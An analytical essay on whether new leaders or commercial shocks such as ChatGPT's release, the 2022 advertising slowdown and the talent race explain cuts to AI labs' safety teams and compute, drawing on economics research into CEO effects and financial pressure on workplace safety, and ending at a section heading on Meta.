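# Commercial shocks that coincide with leadership changes at AI labs

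## Why leadership changes and business pressure are hard to separate

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division, are companies or divisions of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each lab devotes some of its staff and computing power to making its models safe. The amount has risen and fallen over the years, often in the same months as a leadership change. A leadership change here means the arrival, departure or reassignment of someone who can decide how the lab divides its resources, from the chief executive down to the head of research or safety. When a safety team shrinks after new leaders arrive, observers tend to conclude that the new leaders worry less about AI risk.

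Most of these changes, though, fell close to a commercial shock, meaning a sudden change in a lab's revenue, competition, hiring costs or need for capital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 and its rivals hurried to respond. Advertising income slowed in 2022 and 2023, and in 2025 the labs bid against each other for researchers. Such a shock is a possible confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can produce a false link between them. A shortage of money may lead a lab both to replace its head of research and to cut its safety team, but to outsiders the new head would appear responsible for the cuts.

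### An argument from resignations

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike resigned. OpenAI also dissolved the Superalignment team they ran, which worked on ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Within days, the law professor Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, that the best explanation was that the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Leike had said as much, and two members of OpenAI's governance team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, had also quit. Salib reasoned that a researcher who thinks AI could be catastrophic would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned safety work, because it was about the best place to work, with the strongest models to study and a good position from which to raise the alarm.

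That last step is too strong. A better offer of computing power from another lab would also do as a reason.

Salib considered other explanations. One was that the team had become obsolete and its heads were trying to stay relevant. He answered that both men could have moved to prestigious work at OpenAI on making models more capable. This rules out the idea that they were protecting their jobs, but it doesn't show whether the managers who closed the team still thought it was useful. Another explanation was that views inside the company had honestly changed. In that case, he wrote, closing the team ten months after launching it was "wildly irresponsible". That may be true, but it doesn't make the explanation less likely. He also doubted that the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 had been ordinary corporate politics, given who left afterwards.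 And he rejected the idea that the talk of extinction had been hype, because makers of dangerous products usually play the danger down.

Salib did not separate belief from commercial pressure. Altman ran OpenAI both when it announced the safety team and when it dissolved it, and nothing in the resignations shows that his opinion of the risk had changed. Salib's closing paragraph suggests a commercial explanation, that with user counts and valuation soaring, OpenAI may be "simply beginning to act like a normal company". That could happen under a chief executive whose beliefs had not changed at all. Leike's complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute" is ambiguous in the same way. Customers and every research team at a fast-growing lab want the same chips, so a safety team may run short because the lab's leaders stopped caring about safety or because everyone ran short.

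Readers mostly resolve such ambiguities according to what they already believe. When a group of OpenAI whistleblowers published a warning letter in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that it would be a "Rorschach test", which readers would interpret based on their opinion of the AI safety movement.

### What counts as safety resources

Safety resources are the staff, computing power, money and decision rights that a lab devotes to making its models safe. Outsiders have only partial information about each.

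Even safety staff are hard to count. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Any such count has to guess at the people who work on safety only some of the time. Even a team's existence can be disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts that OpenAI denied a press report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, warns that OpenAI and Anthropic release even their total staff numbers sporadically, so a reported figure may be months old. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that it is unclear whether AI tools raise the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, so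 ten safety researchers today may not be equivalent to ten in 2023. They propose that labs track headcount and the distribution of computing power, among other things, and hold that no single metric is enough.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports how much of the company's research computing went to safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Anthropic called these numbers conservative because it had counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*,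 instead gave 6 to 12% of "computing resources" and described the use as safety monitoring. Anthropic had measured safety work, not just monitoring, as a share of research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

The economist Gan (2026) adds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the 6% figure relies on best-effort labels for one week, and that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also conceded that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

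Spending is less well documented. Epoch AI divided company spending into research computing, other computing, staffing and everything else, with no separate category for safety. For Anthropic, it could not separate out staffing.

Decision rights have no unit of measurement. Salib describes the formal powers of OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2024. Its members could dismiss the chief executive, and they could declare that OpenAI had built "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person), which would end the rights of outside partners such as Microsoft to OpenAI's technology. Such powers don't appear in a budget, and they can fail when used. By Salib's account, the board tried to dismiss Altman in 2023, but its safety-focused members ended up off the board and Altman remained in charge. The power to hold back a product is also a decision right. Gan reports that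 Anthropic, in the registration statement it filed before a planned share sale, says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. A safety team could lose its say in such decisions while keeping all its staff and chips.

Because direct figures are scarce, some analysts use proxies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collects the titles of the labs' published work, uses a language model to sort them into safety and other topics, and estimates how safety's share changed over time at each company. It cautions against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, since listing a paper in an index is different from putting a post on the company's front page. A lab can also change what it publishes without changing what it works on.

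### Share and amount

Even when the counts are accurate, safety's share of a lab's staff or computing power can fall while the absolute amount rises. If a lab grows from 300 employees to 900 and its safety staff grows from 30 to 45, the safety team is 50% larger, but its share of employees has dropped from 10% to 5%. A spokesman could then truthfully say that the lab has never employed more safety researchers, and a critic could truthfully say that safety's share of the staff has halved.

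Much of the growth in total staff has little to do with research. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs went from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Not every advertised job gets filled, but hiring in this pattern lowers safety's share of all staff even if no leader has changed their mind. Measuring safety staff as a share of research staff would remove this effect, but outsiders don't know how many research staff the labs have.

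Computing power grows faster still. Gan points out that when a lab's total doubles every six months, a constant 5% share doubles too. By Gan's figures, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew at about that rate, quadrupling from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A lab on that path could halve safety's share of its computing over the year and still spend twice as much on it.

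Promises of resources can be either a share of a total or a fixed amount, which makes them easy to misread. In a 2024 appeal that Gan cites, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked for a share, at least a third of AI research budgets. OpenAI's 2023 promise to the Superalignment team was a fixed amount, 20% of the computing power it had secured to that date, spread over four years. Salib shortened this to 20% of the company's computing resources, which reads as a share. Once the company's total computing power has doubled, the amount OpenAI promised is only a tenth of it.

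Whether the amount of safety work or its share of research matters more depends on how that work reduces risk. Testing a new model for dangerous skills takes a certain amount of work regardless of the size of the sales force, so the amount matters more for that purpose. If danger rises with the pace of capability research, the share is more informative. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge grows with the share, not the amount. The share is probably the better guide to leaders' beliefs, because growth alone can raise the amount.

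### Four causal routes

Suppose a lab appoints a new head of research in March, and by June the share of its researchers and chips devoted to safety has dropped. Most observers would say the new head moved them to other projects because he or she thinks catastrophe is unlikely, and that the share would have held if the old head had stayed.

When a lab gives safety research less computing power after a leadership change, commercial pressure alone may explain the drop. If a competitor releases a better model and customers leave, the old leader might have shifted chips to catch up just as the new one did. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, gave a similar explanation. Fortune (2024) reported that he wrote that AI companies do not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, because private and societal interests diverge and because credible commitments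 to a level of safety are hard to make and verify, which rewards cutting corners. If he is right, replacing a leader would change less than regulation would.

A shock can also cause both the leadership change and the new allocation. A company preparing to sell shares may simplify its management, lose some executives and merge small teams into larger ones. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *Αναταράξεις στην OpenAI ενόψει της ιστορικής εισόδου στο χρηματιστήριο*, cites a Financial Times report that some investors saw OpenAI's 2026 departures and reshuffles as expected preparation for a public offering. On that reading, neither the departing executives nor their replacements caused the change in safety teams.

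Finally, the cut may come first and drive the leader out. Leike fits this account better than he fits the one about beliefs. He said the shortage of computing power began months before he resigned, so his resignation cannot have caused it. His resignation may still have had later effects, because colleagues follow a departing leader, and headcount then falls without any manager cutting a post. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's account that resignations had badly depleted OpenAI's AGI safety researchers, with Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu among those who had left.

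Several of these explanations can be true at once. A leader's beliefs may also matter only under pressure. When chips and money are plentiful, a leader who worries about safety and one who doesn't may fund it about equally, and differ only when they can't fund everything. In that case, a leadership change in a calm year would show no effect of beliefs, and it would be wrong to conclude that beliefs never matter.

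### Four tests for a transition

To isolate one cause, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so that they can measure its effect as in a trial. In studies of company leaders, this is usually an exogenous departure, an exit caused by something unrelated to the company's business, such as death or illness. A leadership change at an AI lab would have to meet four conditions to isolate the effect of beliefs.

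1. The leader's exit had causes unrelated to the business. A resignation in protest fails, and so does a dismissal after poor results.
2. The successor's beliefs about AI risk demonstrably differ from the predecessor's. If a like-minded deputy takes over, nothing has changed whose effect anyone could measure.
3. No commercial shock fell in the window of comparison.
4. Someone measured safety resources before and after, on the same definitions.

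Even when a leader leaves for a reason unrelated to the business, such as illness, the board still chooses the successor, and a board worried about competition may choose someone more commercial. The effects of the new leader's beliefs are then hard to separate from those of business pressure. Some effects also take longer to appear than others. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", as quoted by Gan, so a new leader there could presumably redirect chips within weeks, whereas hiring or shrinking a team takes much longer. In this industry, a period long enough to capture the change in staff will almost certainly include a commercial shock.

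Difference-in-differences can partly separate the effects of a leadership change from those of business pressure. It subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. The method needs a second lab that the first lab's leadership change did not affect. That condition fails when researchers leave the first lab for the second, a problem called spillover.

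### How anyone can know what a leader believes

The test of the successor's beliefs needs evidence from outside the budget. It is circular to say that a leader cut safety spending because she did not care about safety if the only evidence that she did not care is the cut. The remaining evidence is mostly signed statements, testimony to legislators or courts, and the leader's own writing.

In 2023 Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI created its Superalignment team that year and dissolved it in 2024. His stated belief is consistent with both decisions, so it cannot explain the change. Leaders also tend to take public positions at the same time, in response to events. Ghaffary describes a few days in September 2026 when several did so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation and a broader slowdown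 in a 3,800-word essay. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg recommended independent evaluators. Their positions differed, but each man was also addressing regulators, investors and possible recruits. Anthropic filed its registration statement the following month, and Amodei's essay could have been a sincere appeal that put the share price at risk or good publicity for a company that markets itself as careful.

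Things a person wrote before taking the job are stronger evidence because they are less influenced by the employer's interests. Testimony under oath is also stronger because lying carries a penalty, although a witness can be truthful but vague. The strongest evidence is an act that required the person to give something up. Leike gave up a senior post at the leading lab, which is good evidence of what Leike believed. It is weaker evidence of what Altman believed, since Altman kept his post and had no comparable choice to make in public.

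## What studies of other companies show

Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether a new chief executive changes what a company does, or whether trouble at the company leads to both the new chief executive and the new policy. They have far more cases to study than the AI industry offers. They usually measure research spending, investment or profit, mostly at companies listed on American stock exchanges. A smaller group of studies examines how safety in workplaces and airlines changes when money is short.

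### Managers who change companies

If one person runs a company for the whole period under study, researchers can't separate that person's habits from the company's. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, avoided this problem by following managers who changed companies. Using records of large American companies from 1969 to 1999, they selected top executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies. The sample had slightly over 500 executives at about 600 companies, and 117 of the executives had moved from one chief executive job to another.

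For most of the policies they studied, they fitted an equation of this form:

y(i,t) = α(t) + γ(i) + βX(i,t) + λ(CEO) + λ(CFO) + λ(other) + ε(i,t)

Here y might be research spending at company i in year t. The term α covers whatever affected every company that year, γ covers lasting differences between companies, and X covers traits that change over time, such as size and cash flow. The λ terms belong to individual chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. Each manager keeps the same λ at both companies. A manager gets a positive λ if research spending at both companies was higher during their time there than the company's size and profits predict.

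Bertrand and Schoar then compared how much of the variation the equation accounts for with and without the managers. They used adjusted R², which penalises an equation for having more terms.

| Outcome | Company, year and finances | Adding chief executives | Adding all top managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Advertising | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| Capital spending | 91% | 94% | 96% |
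| Administrative costs | 46% | 83% | 83% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% |

Differences between chief executives explain one additional percentage point of the variation in research spending, and differences between the managers below them, many of whom ran divisions, explain another four. If the same holds at an AI lab, a new head of research could affect how the lab divides its resources more than a new chief executive would.

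The authors claimed less than later readers often do. They wrote that "there is no such thing as a random allocation of top executives to firms", so they were not estimating the causal effect of managers. They also left open whether managers differ in preferences, skill or opinions. λ combines all three, so it can't be used to study managers' beliefs separately.

Some evidence links managers' outlook to their background. Bertrand and Schoar found that chief executives from older generations were more conservative and that those with business degrees were more aggressive. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who had started their careers in a recession spent less on research and capital projects. People don't control the state of the economy when they start work, but these differences may still reflect whom boards hire, since a cautious company may look for a cautious chief executive.

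Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the 2003 results and got weaker ones. They then ran a placebo test by randomly assigning the managers to companies where they had never worked. The manager terms should have explained nothing in this test, but the shuffled data gave results about as strong as the real data. They concluded that much of the apparent effect may be a statistical artefact, or that managerial style is too complicated to see in financial statements.

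Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, partly defended the method. In his simulations of companies and managers, when few managers moved, shuffling could leave the fit almost unchanged even if managers did have an effect. A failed placebo test is therefore ambiguous. He recommended comparing the result with what shuffling does to simulated data of the same structure, separately for each dataset and outcome. He also found that the method understates individual effects, especially when more people share the decisions at each company. This would be a problem at a lab where a chief executive, a president and a chief scientist all have a say.

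*The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) applied the same method to companies' exposure to market-wide risk and again found that individual managers matter. The dispute is unsettled, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact percentages in the table. Even if the percentages are accurate, chief executives have only a small influence on research spending.

### Poor results that come first

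Research budgets often fall around the time a chief executive leaves. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, examined why, using chief executive changes from Forbes magazine's pay surveys of 1971 to 1989. Du and Lin (2011), in *CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions*, report that in this study new chief executives cut research in each of their first four years, and that their predecessors had not cut it in their final years. The data therefore didn't support the theory that executives close to retirement cut research because they won't be around when it pays off.

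Murphy and Zimmerman's analysis suggests that poor results, rather than the new chief executives, led to the cuts. When they split the companies by performance, the cuts appeared only at those that had been doing badly. At good performers, research and advertising spending, adjusted for the market, was about the same before and after the change. They then fitted a set of equations that allowed for poor results causing both the old chief executive's exit and the cuts. In that model, the change of chief executive had no statistically significant link to research, advertising or capital spending.

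In Du and Lin's data, from 1992 to 2004, spending on research and advertising rose more under new chief executives who replaced someone the board had forced out, who had spent less time at the company or who received more of their pay in stock options. The stock option result suggests that a leader's policy can follow from the pay contract as well as from conviction. The board writes that contract, so it may be paying for the policy it wants.

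Some evidence also suggests that new leaders make decisions their predecessors would not have made. Du and Lin describe a 1995 study by Michael Weisbach of 270 acquisitions by 200 companies. When the chief executive changed, the company became more likely to sell an acquisition that was doing badly and less likely to sell one that was doing well. This was true after ordinary departures as well as forced ones, which suggested that poor results were not causing both the departure and the sale.

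The new chief executives may have had the same views about business as their predecessors but no stake in defending someone else's mistake. For the same reason, a new research head at a lab could close a predecessor's safety team without having any particular opinion about AI risk.

### Exits that the company did not choose

Economists distinguish endogenous departures, which the company's situation caused, from exogenous ones, which it did not. A departure is endogenous when, for example, a board dismisses a leader after a bad year. Comparing the two types should show how much of the change after a typical exit comes from the new leader.

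Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, made this comparison across a large panel of American companies. An earlier version covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 (introduced by Small, 2011, in *Managers Who Lack Style*, on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum). It treated exits as exogenous if they were due to death, poor health or, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirement. It found no significant abnormal change in asset growth, investment, debt or profitability after these exits.

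The published paper rightly concentrates on how widely the changes vary. If one new chief executive raises research spending by four points and another cuts it by four, the average change is zero, but the spread would reflect the difference each made. Fee and colleagues found no unusual spread after exogenous departures but unusually large policy changes after endogenous ones.

Fee and colleagues also concluded that the F-test, the standard test for managerial style, is inappropriate for that purpose. The test measures whether a group of terms, here one for each manager, improves an equation's fit by more than chance would. One way it can mislead is that company policies change slowly. If a company spends heavily on research for six years and then lightly for six, any manager who happened to be there for the heavy years will seem to have a heavy-spending style. Bertrand and Schoar had tried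 to guard against this by averaging each manager's years at a company into one observation, and reported that their results held.

The 2013 paper's findings are consistent with leaders having an effect, because boards choose successors. Suppose a chief executive who spends heavily on research dies, and the board, which is happy with that spending, hires another heavy spender. The budget stays where it was. At a similar company, the board wants to cut research, so it dismisses the heavy spender and hires someone with a record of cutting, and the budget falls. In both companies the chief executive's inclinations set the budget, but a researcher who looked only at deaths would find no effect.

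Bertrand and Schoar noted that if a company's best strategy never changed, each new manager would continue the last one's style, and their method would detect no effect of individual managers.

Fee and colleagues had evidence against another explanation for the pattern, that chief executives are figureheads who carry out whatever the board decides. Policy changes after endogenous departures were larger at companies that could probably draw on a deeper pool of candidates. The depth of the pool should make little difference if anybody in the job would have done the same thing. They took the result as a sign that chief executives' styles do affect policy and that boards anticipate this when they hire. The evidence is indirect, since industries with many interchangeable executives may also change faster.

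If they are right, a lab's decision to cut safety work may not have a single cause. Commercial pressure could have made the board want the cut, and the new research head's beliefs could have made him the person to hire. His beliefs would matter little if the board could easily have found someone else willing to make the cut. But if nearly everyone qualified to run research at a frontier lab would have refused, the beliefs of that small group would limit what the board could do.

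### Deaths and hospital stays

The most thorough study of chief executives' deaths partly revises the 2013 result. In *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, latest version May 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth found 449 deaths in office at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden, with no earlier sign of illness. They left out ten suicides because the company's troubles might have contributed to them, and checked that share prices had not been doing badly before the sudden deaths.

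When an executive died suddenly, the company's share price fell by an average of about 1% over four days, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But the price fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Over a normal four-day period, the corresponding figures for the same companies were about 6% down and 6% up. Investors evidently thought that some of the executives had been very valuable and that others had been a burden.

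Investors also seem to have been right. The average return on assets barely changed after a sudden death, just as Fee and colleagues had found, but the changes at individual companies varied unusually widely. Companies whose shares had fallen most tended to become less profitable, and over three years they failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies. Those whose shares had risen most failed 5.7 points less often. Jenter and colleagues explain the near-zero average as good and bad effects cancelling out.

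Fee and colleagues had looked for such a spread and not found it. The most likely reason is that they studied only 109 deaths and didn't separate sudden deaths from those after an illness. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual changes in performance after non-sudden deaths, so combining the two kinds would dilute the effect.

The study is less encouraging about how a lab divides its resources than about its profits. Jenter and colleagues found unusually large changes in sales growth, dividends and cash holdings after leaders died suddenly. They also tracked research spending, but it isn't among the policies they single out. A leader's death can greatly affect a company's value without changing its research budget much.

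Deaths also have a weakness as tests of whether a leader's beliefs affect a company, because they often put a close colleague in charge who may well share the predecessor's views. The median company took 15 days to name a permanent successor, and every successor named within a week came from inside the company. Fewer than a quarter of all successors were outsiders.

Illness is harder to interpret than sudden death. Where Jenter and colleagues could date the start of an illness, it lasted about six months on average. They point out that the longer an illness lasts, the more staying in office becomes a choice, and that choice may depend on the company's performance or the strength of its board. An executive who steps down for health reasons, as Fidji Simo did at OpenAI, is closer to this group than to executives killed in car accidents.

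When a chief executive goes into hospital and later returns, the company is without its leader for a time, but the board doesn't choose a new one. A 2020 study of Danish companies by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon found that profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital, and financial distress became more likely. This is good evidence that chief executives do useful work, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs matter, because those stay the same throughout.

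Some of the largest effects come from places where one person has a lot of power. In their review of earlier research, Jenter and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian start-ups and a 2025 study of American ones, in which an entrepreneur's death had large negative effects on survival, growth and profit. *Do Leaders Matter?*, by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), found a similar pattern among 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, and the effect was strong in autocracies and absent in democracies. A leader whom nobody can overrule has more room to act on personal beliefs. Countries are only loosely comparable to companies, but by this reasoning a leader's beliefs are more likely to have a visible effect at a lab whose board can't restrain its founder than at a typical listed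 company.

### Shocks that remove leaders

Commercial pressure is a confounder only if it affects both who runs the company and what the company spends. The cleanest evidence comes from international trade, because a tariff cut exposes a whole industry to foreign competition at once and no single company's management causes it. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* examines major tariff cuts and finds that forced departures of chief executives became more likely after them, and more closely tied to company performance. Companies that forced out their chief executive then improved compared with similar companies that kept theirs, which suggests that competition can lead to both a leadership change and better results.

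Researchers disagree about whether leaders also lose their jobs because of general bad luck. In theory, a board should ignore conditions that affect the whole industry and judge the chief executive on how the company did compared with its rivals. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, used a hand-collected sample of 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards don't do this. If an industry's performance dropped from the best tenth to the worst tenth, the probability that a chief executive would be forced out doubled. Bad returns in the stock market as a whole had a similar but weaker effect.

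Fee, Hadlock and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover*, disagreed. They varied the definition of a forced exit and the way of measuring returns, and the industry effect was unconvincing in almost all of their models. They could produce one by choosing a particular model from the many reasonable ones, but it didn't hold up under their other checks. Under every method they tried, chief executives were more likely to leave when their own company did badly. Dirk Jenter co-wrote both *Good and Bad CEOs* and the turnover study, and Fee's group thanked him for comments on the 2015 paper.

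The argument depends partly on who counts as dismissed. Companies seldom announce that they have fired someone, so researchers rely on press reports and, where there are none, on age. They usually treat a chief executive who leaves before 60 as probably forced out. Fee and colleagues warn that journalists may be more likely to call an exit forced when the company is struggling, in which case the link between bad results and dismissal partly reflects press coverage. Accounts of departures from AI labs probably have the same bias, since a reporter who knows that a lab is losing ground will look for signs of a firing.

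Boards may also weigh industry performance differently in booms and recessions. *CEO Turnovers Due to Poor Industry Performances* reports that when boards decide whether to keep a chief executive, the company's own share performance counts for more than its industry's in recessions and for less in booms. AI has been in a boom for most of the years in question.

The safest assumption is therefore that a lab's own setbacks make a leadership change more likely, and that the effect of an industry-wide slump is uncertain. A rival's better model counts as one of the lab's own setbacks if customers leave because of it. The advertising slowdown of 2022 and 2023, which hit Google, Meta and Twitter together, is closer to an industry-wide slump.

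### Money pressure and safety

Commercial pressure may also reduce safety without a change of leader. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) compared injury rates at American companies with the companies' finances. Workers suffered more injuries where companies had more debt and after cash flow fell unexpectedly. Injuries fell when companies received unexpected extra cash, which makes it harder to argue that careless management caused both the debt and the injuries. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less, so skimping on safety had a financial cost.

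Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found a similar pattern among 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits went with higher rates of accidents and incidents, especially at smaller carriers. This is weaker evidence of causation, since a badly run airline could both lose money and fly less safely.

Pressure can have this effect at companies that are not in trouble. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* that injury and illness rates were higher at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten stock analysts' profit forecasts than at those that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. Poor results alone do not explain this pattern, since the companies that missed their forecasts had lower rates. Managers at the companies with higher rates seem to have strained to meet the forecast. They gave workers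 heavier workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can be reduced without stopping production.

A safety research team at an AI lab is discretionary spending in that sense, because a lab that loses a team working on problems several years away can still release a model next month.

The link was stronger where unions had less presence, and where a company's insurance premiums for workplace injuries depended less on how many claims its workers made. So the damage was greater where the company faced fewer consequences for it, which fits Miles Brundage's argument about incentives at AI companies.

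None of these three studies depends on a change of leader, and they are the best evidence that pressure alone can reduce safety. They don't show that every company under pressure reduces safety to the same degree. Two chief executives could face the same forecast and make different choices, and an average over many companies would hide the difference.

### From listed companies to AI labs

Google and Meta resemble the companies in these studies in that they are listed, profitable and more than twenty years old. OpenAI and Anthropic are far less typical because they are young and still led by founders. They also spend far more. The median company in Jenter and colleagues' sample had annual sales of $85 million, and Anthropic spent more than sixty times that on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

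Individual leaders are more likely to matter at young companies and those controlled by founders. In the study of sudden deaths, share prices fell by 4% on average at companies that had gone public within the past six years and hardly moved at those that had been public longer. Prices fell by nearly 6% when founders younger than 59 died and rose by 7% when founders older than 65 died. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, so how good or bad they are has a larger effect on the company. In Denmark, where most of the companies studied were private, a chief executive's death hurt performance more in fast-growing and research-intensive industries.

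Chief executives may have less influence at larger companies. Share prices fell by almost 7% when the chief executive of a small company died and rose slightly when the chief executive of a large one did, possibly because the head of a small company is involved in more of its decisions. A frontier lab had only a few hundred staff a few years ago and may have several thousand now, so its chief executive may have had more influence over the safety budget in 2021 than in 2026, even if their beliefs stayed the same.

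The evidence on financial pressure is harder to apply to AI labs. The studies of injuries concern companies that are short of cash or trying to meet a profit forecast. A private lab that loses money has no analysts' forecast to meet, and for much of this period investors were offering the leading labs more money than ever. Going by Cohn and Wardlaw's results, more cash should improve safety. But labs may instead be short of chips and experienced researchers, which take time to acquire even with ample money. Jan Leike complained about a shortage of computing power, not funds. A well-funded lab in a race can still see any chips given to safety work as a loss to its next model.

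The tariff cuts exposed companies in many industries to more competition, so researchers could compare them with companies that were not exposed. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and a major release by one affects all the others, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with.

Private labs also lack a daily share price, which was Jenter and colleagues' best guide to which leaders had mattered. Alphabet and Meta have one, but it mostly reflects their advertising businesses.

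The largest gap is in what the studies measure. Company accounts report total research spending, and safety work is a small part of that total at a lab. A new head of research could halve safety's share of the researchers and chips without changing the research budget, and Bertrand and Schoar's equation would show no effect. The injury studies come closer to measuring what people care about, but they count accidents that happen within months and that insurers and regulators can see. If a lab neglects research on controlling future models, there may be no accidents to count for years.

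## Meta, Google and Twitter from 2022 to 2023

Meta, Google and Twitter earned most of their money from advertising, and advertisers began to limit their spending months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT therefore can't have caused one of these companies to close a team in September 2022. By late 2023 Meta's advertising income was growing fast again, so it is hard to attribute a cut made then to the slowdown. The two shocks overlapped between these periods.

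### The advertising slowdown

In July 2022 Meta reported its first fall in revenue since it went public a decade earlier. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then said that teams were "going to shrink", according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). Results were worse in the next quarter, July to September, when revenue was $27.7 billion, 4% less than a year before (Meta, 2022). Meta showed 17% more ads but earned 18% less from each. Operating profit fell by 46%, and free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell from $9.5 billion to $173 million.

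A strong dollar and rising costs added to the trouble caused by Meta's weak sales. At constant exchange rates, its revenue would have grown by 2%. Costs had risen by 19%, and Meta had 28% more employees than a year before. On 9 November Zuckerberg (2022), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees*, announced more than 11,000 layoffs, about 13% of the staff. He blamed the economy, competition and the loss of data for targeting ads, but also himself, because he had assumed that the pandemic's boom in online shopping would last and had spent accordingly.

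Google's slowdown came later than Meta's and was milder. WNYC's *Meta reports another drop in revenue* (2022) put Google's advertising revenue for July to September at $54.5 billion, down from $56.3 billion the previous quarter. Meta's 4% decline was measured against the previous year, and on that basis Google's advertising revenue was still growing slightly. It fell year over year in the last quarter of 2022, to $59.0 billion from $61.2 billion, according to MediaPost's *Google Earnings Show Advertising Demand Slowing, Posts Drop In Revenue*. YouTube's advertising revenue fell by about 8%. Total revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, still rose by 1%, although TheWrap's *A Tale of Two YouTubes* notes that profits shrank as expenses grew. In January 2023 Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts, roughly 6% of its workforce, and Silicon UK reports that it expected them to cost about $2 billion.

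Twitter's last quarterly report as a listed company, for April to June 2022, showed revenue of $1.18 billion, about 1% less than a year earlier. Elon Musk took the company private in October, and most of what outsiders know about its income after that comes from him.

### ChatGPT and the order of events

ChatGPT had millions of users within days of its release. This was a competitive shock for OpenAI's rivals, and it threatened Google most directly, because people might ask a chatbot their questions instead of using a search engine. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022. Microsoft and Google both presented chatbots in February 2023, and Meta said weeks later that it was working on similar technology (Fortune, 2023).

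The table sets the reorganisations against both shocks.

| Date | Reorganisation | The company's advertising income | ChatGPT released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Meta splits up its AI organisation | Starting to fall | No |
| September 2022 | Meta closes its Responsible Innovation team | Falling | No |
| 4 November 2022 | Twitter lays off about half its staff, including its machine-learning ethics team | Falling | No |
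| 9 November 2022 | Meta announces 11,000 layoffs | Falling | No |
| January 2023 | Google announces 12,000 layoffs | Falling | Yes |
| February 2023 | Meta creates a generative AI product group | Recovering | Yes |
| March 2023 | Meta announces 10,000 more layoffs | Recovering | Yes |
| April 2023 | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind | Roughly flat | Yes |
| November 2023 | Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team | Growing by over 20% a year | Yes |

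Meta and Twitter cut ethics staff in autumn 2022, before either company could have reacted to ChatGPT. The chatbot race therefore did not cause these two cuts, although most later accounts of the period give it as the reason companies gave up on ethics teams.

### Meta under one chief executive

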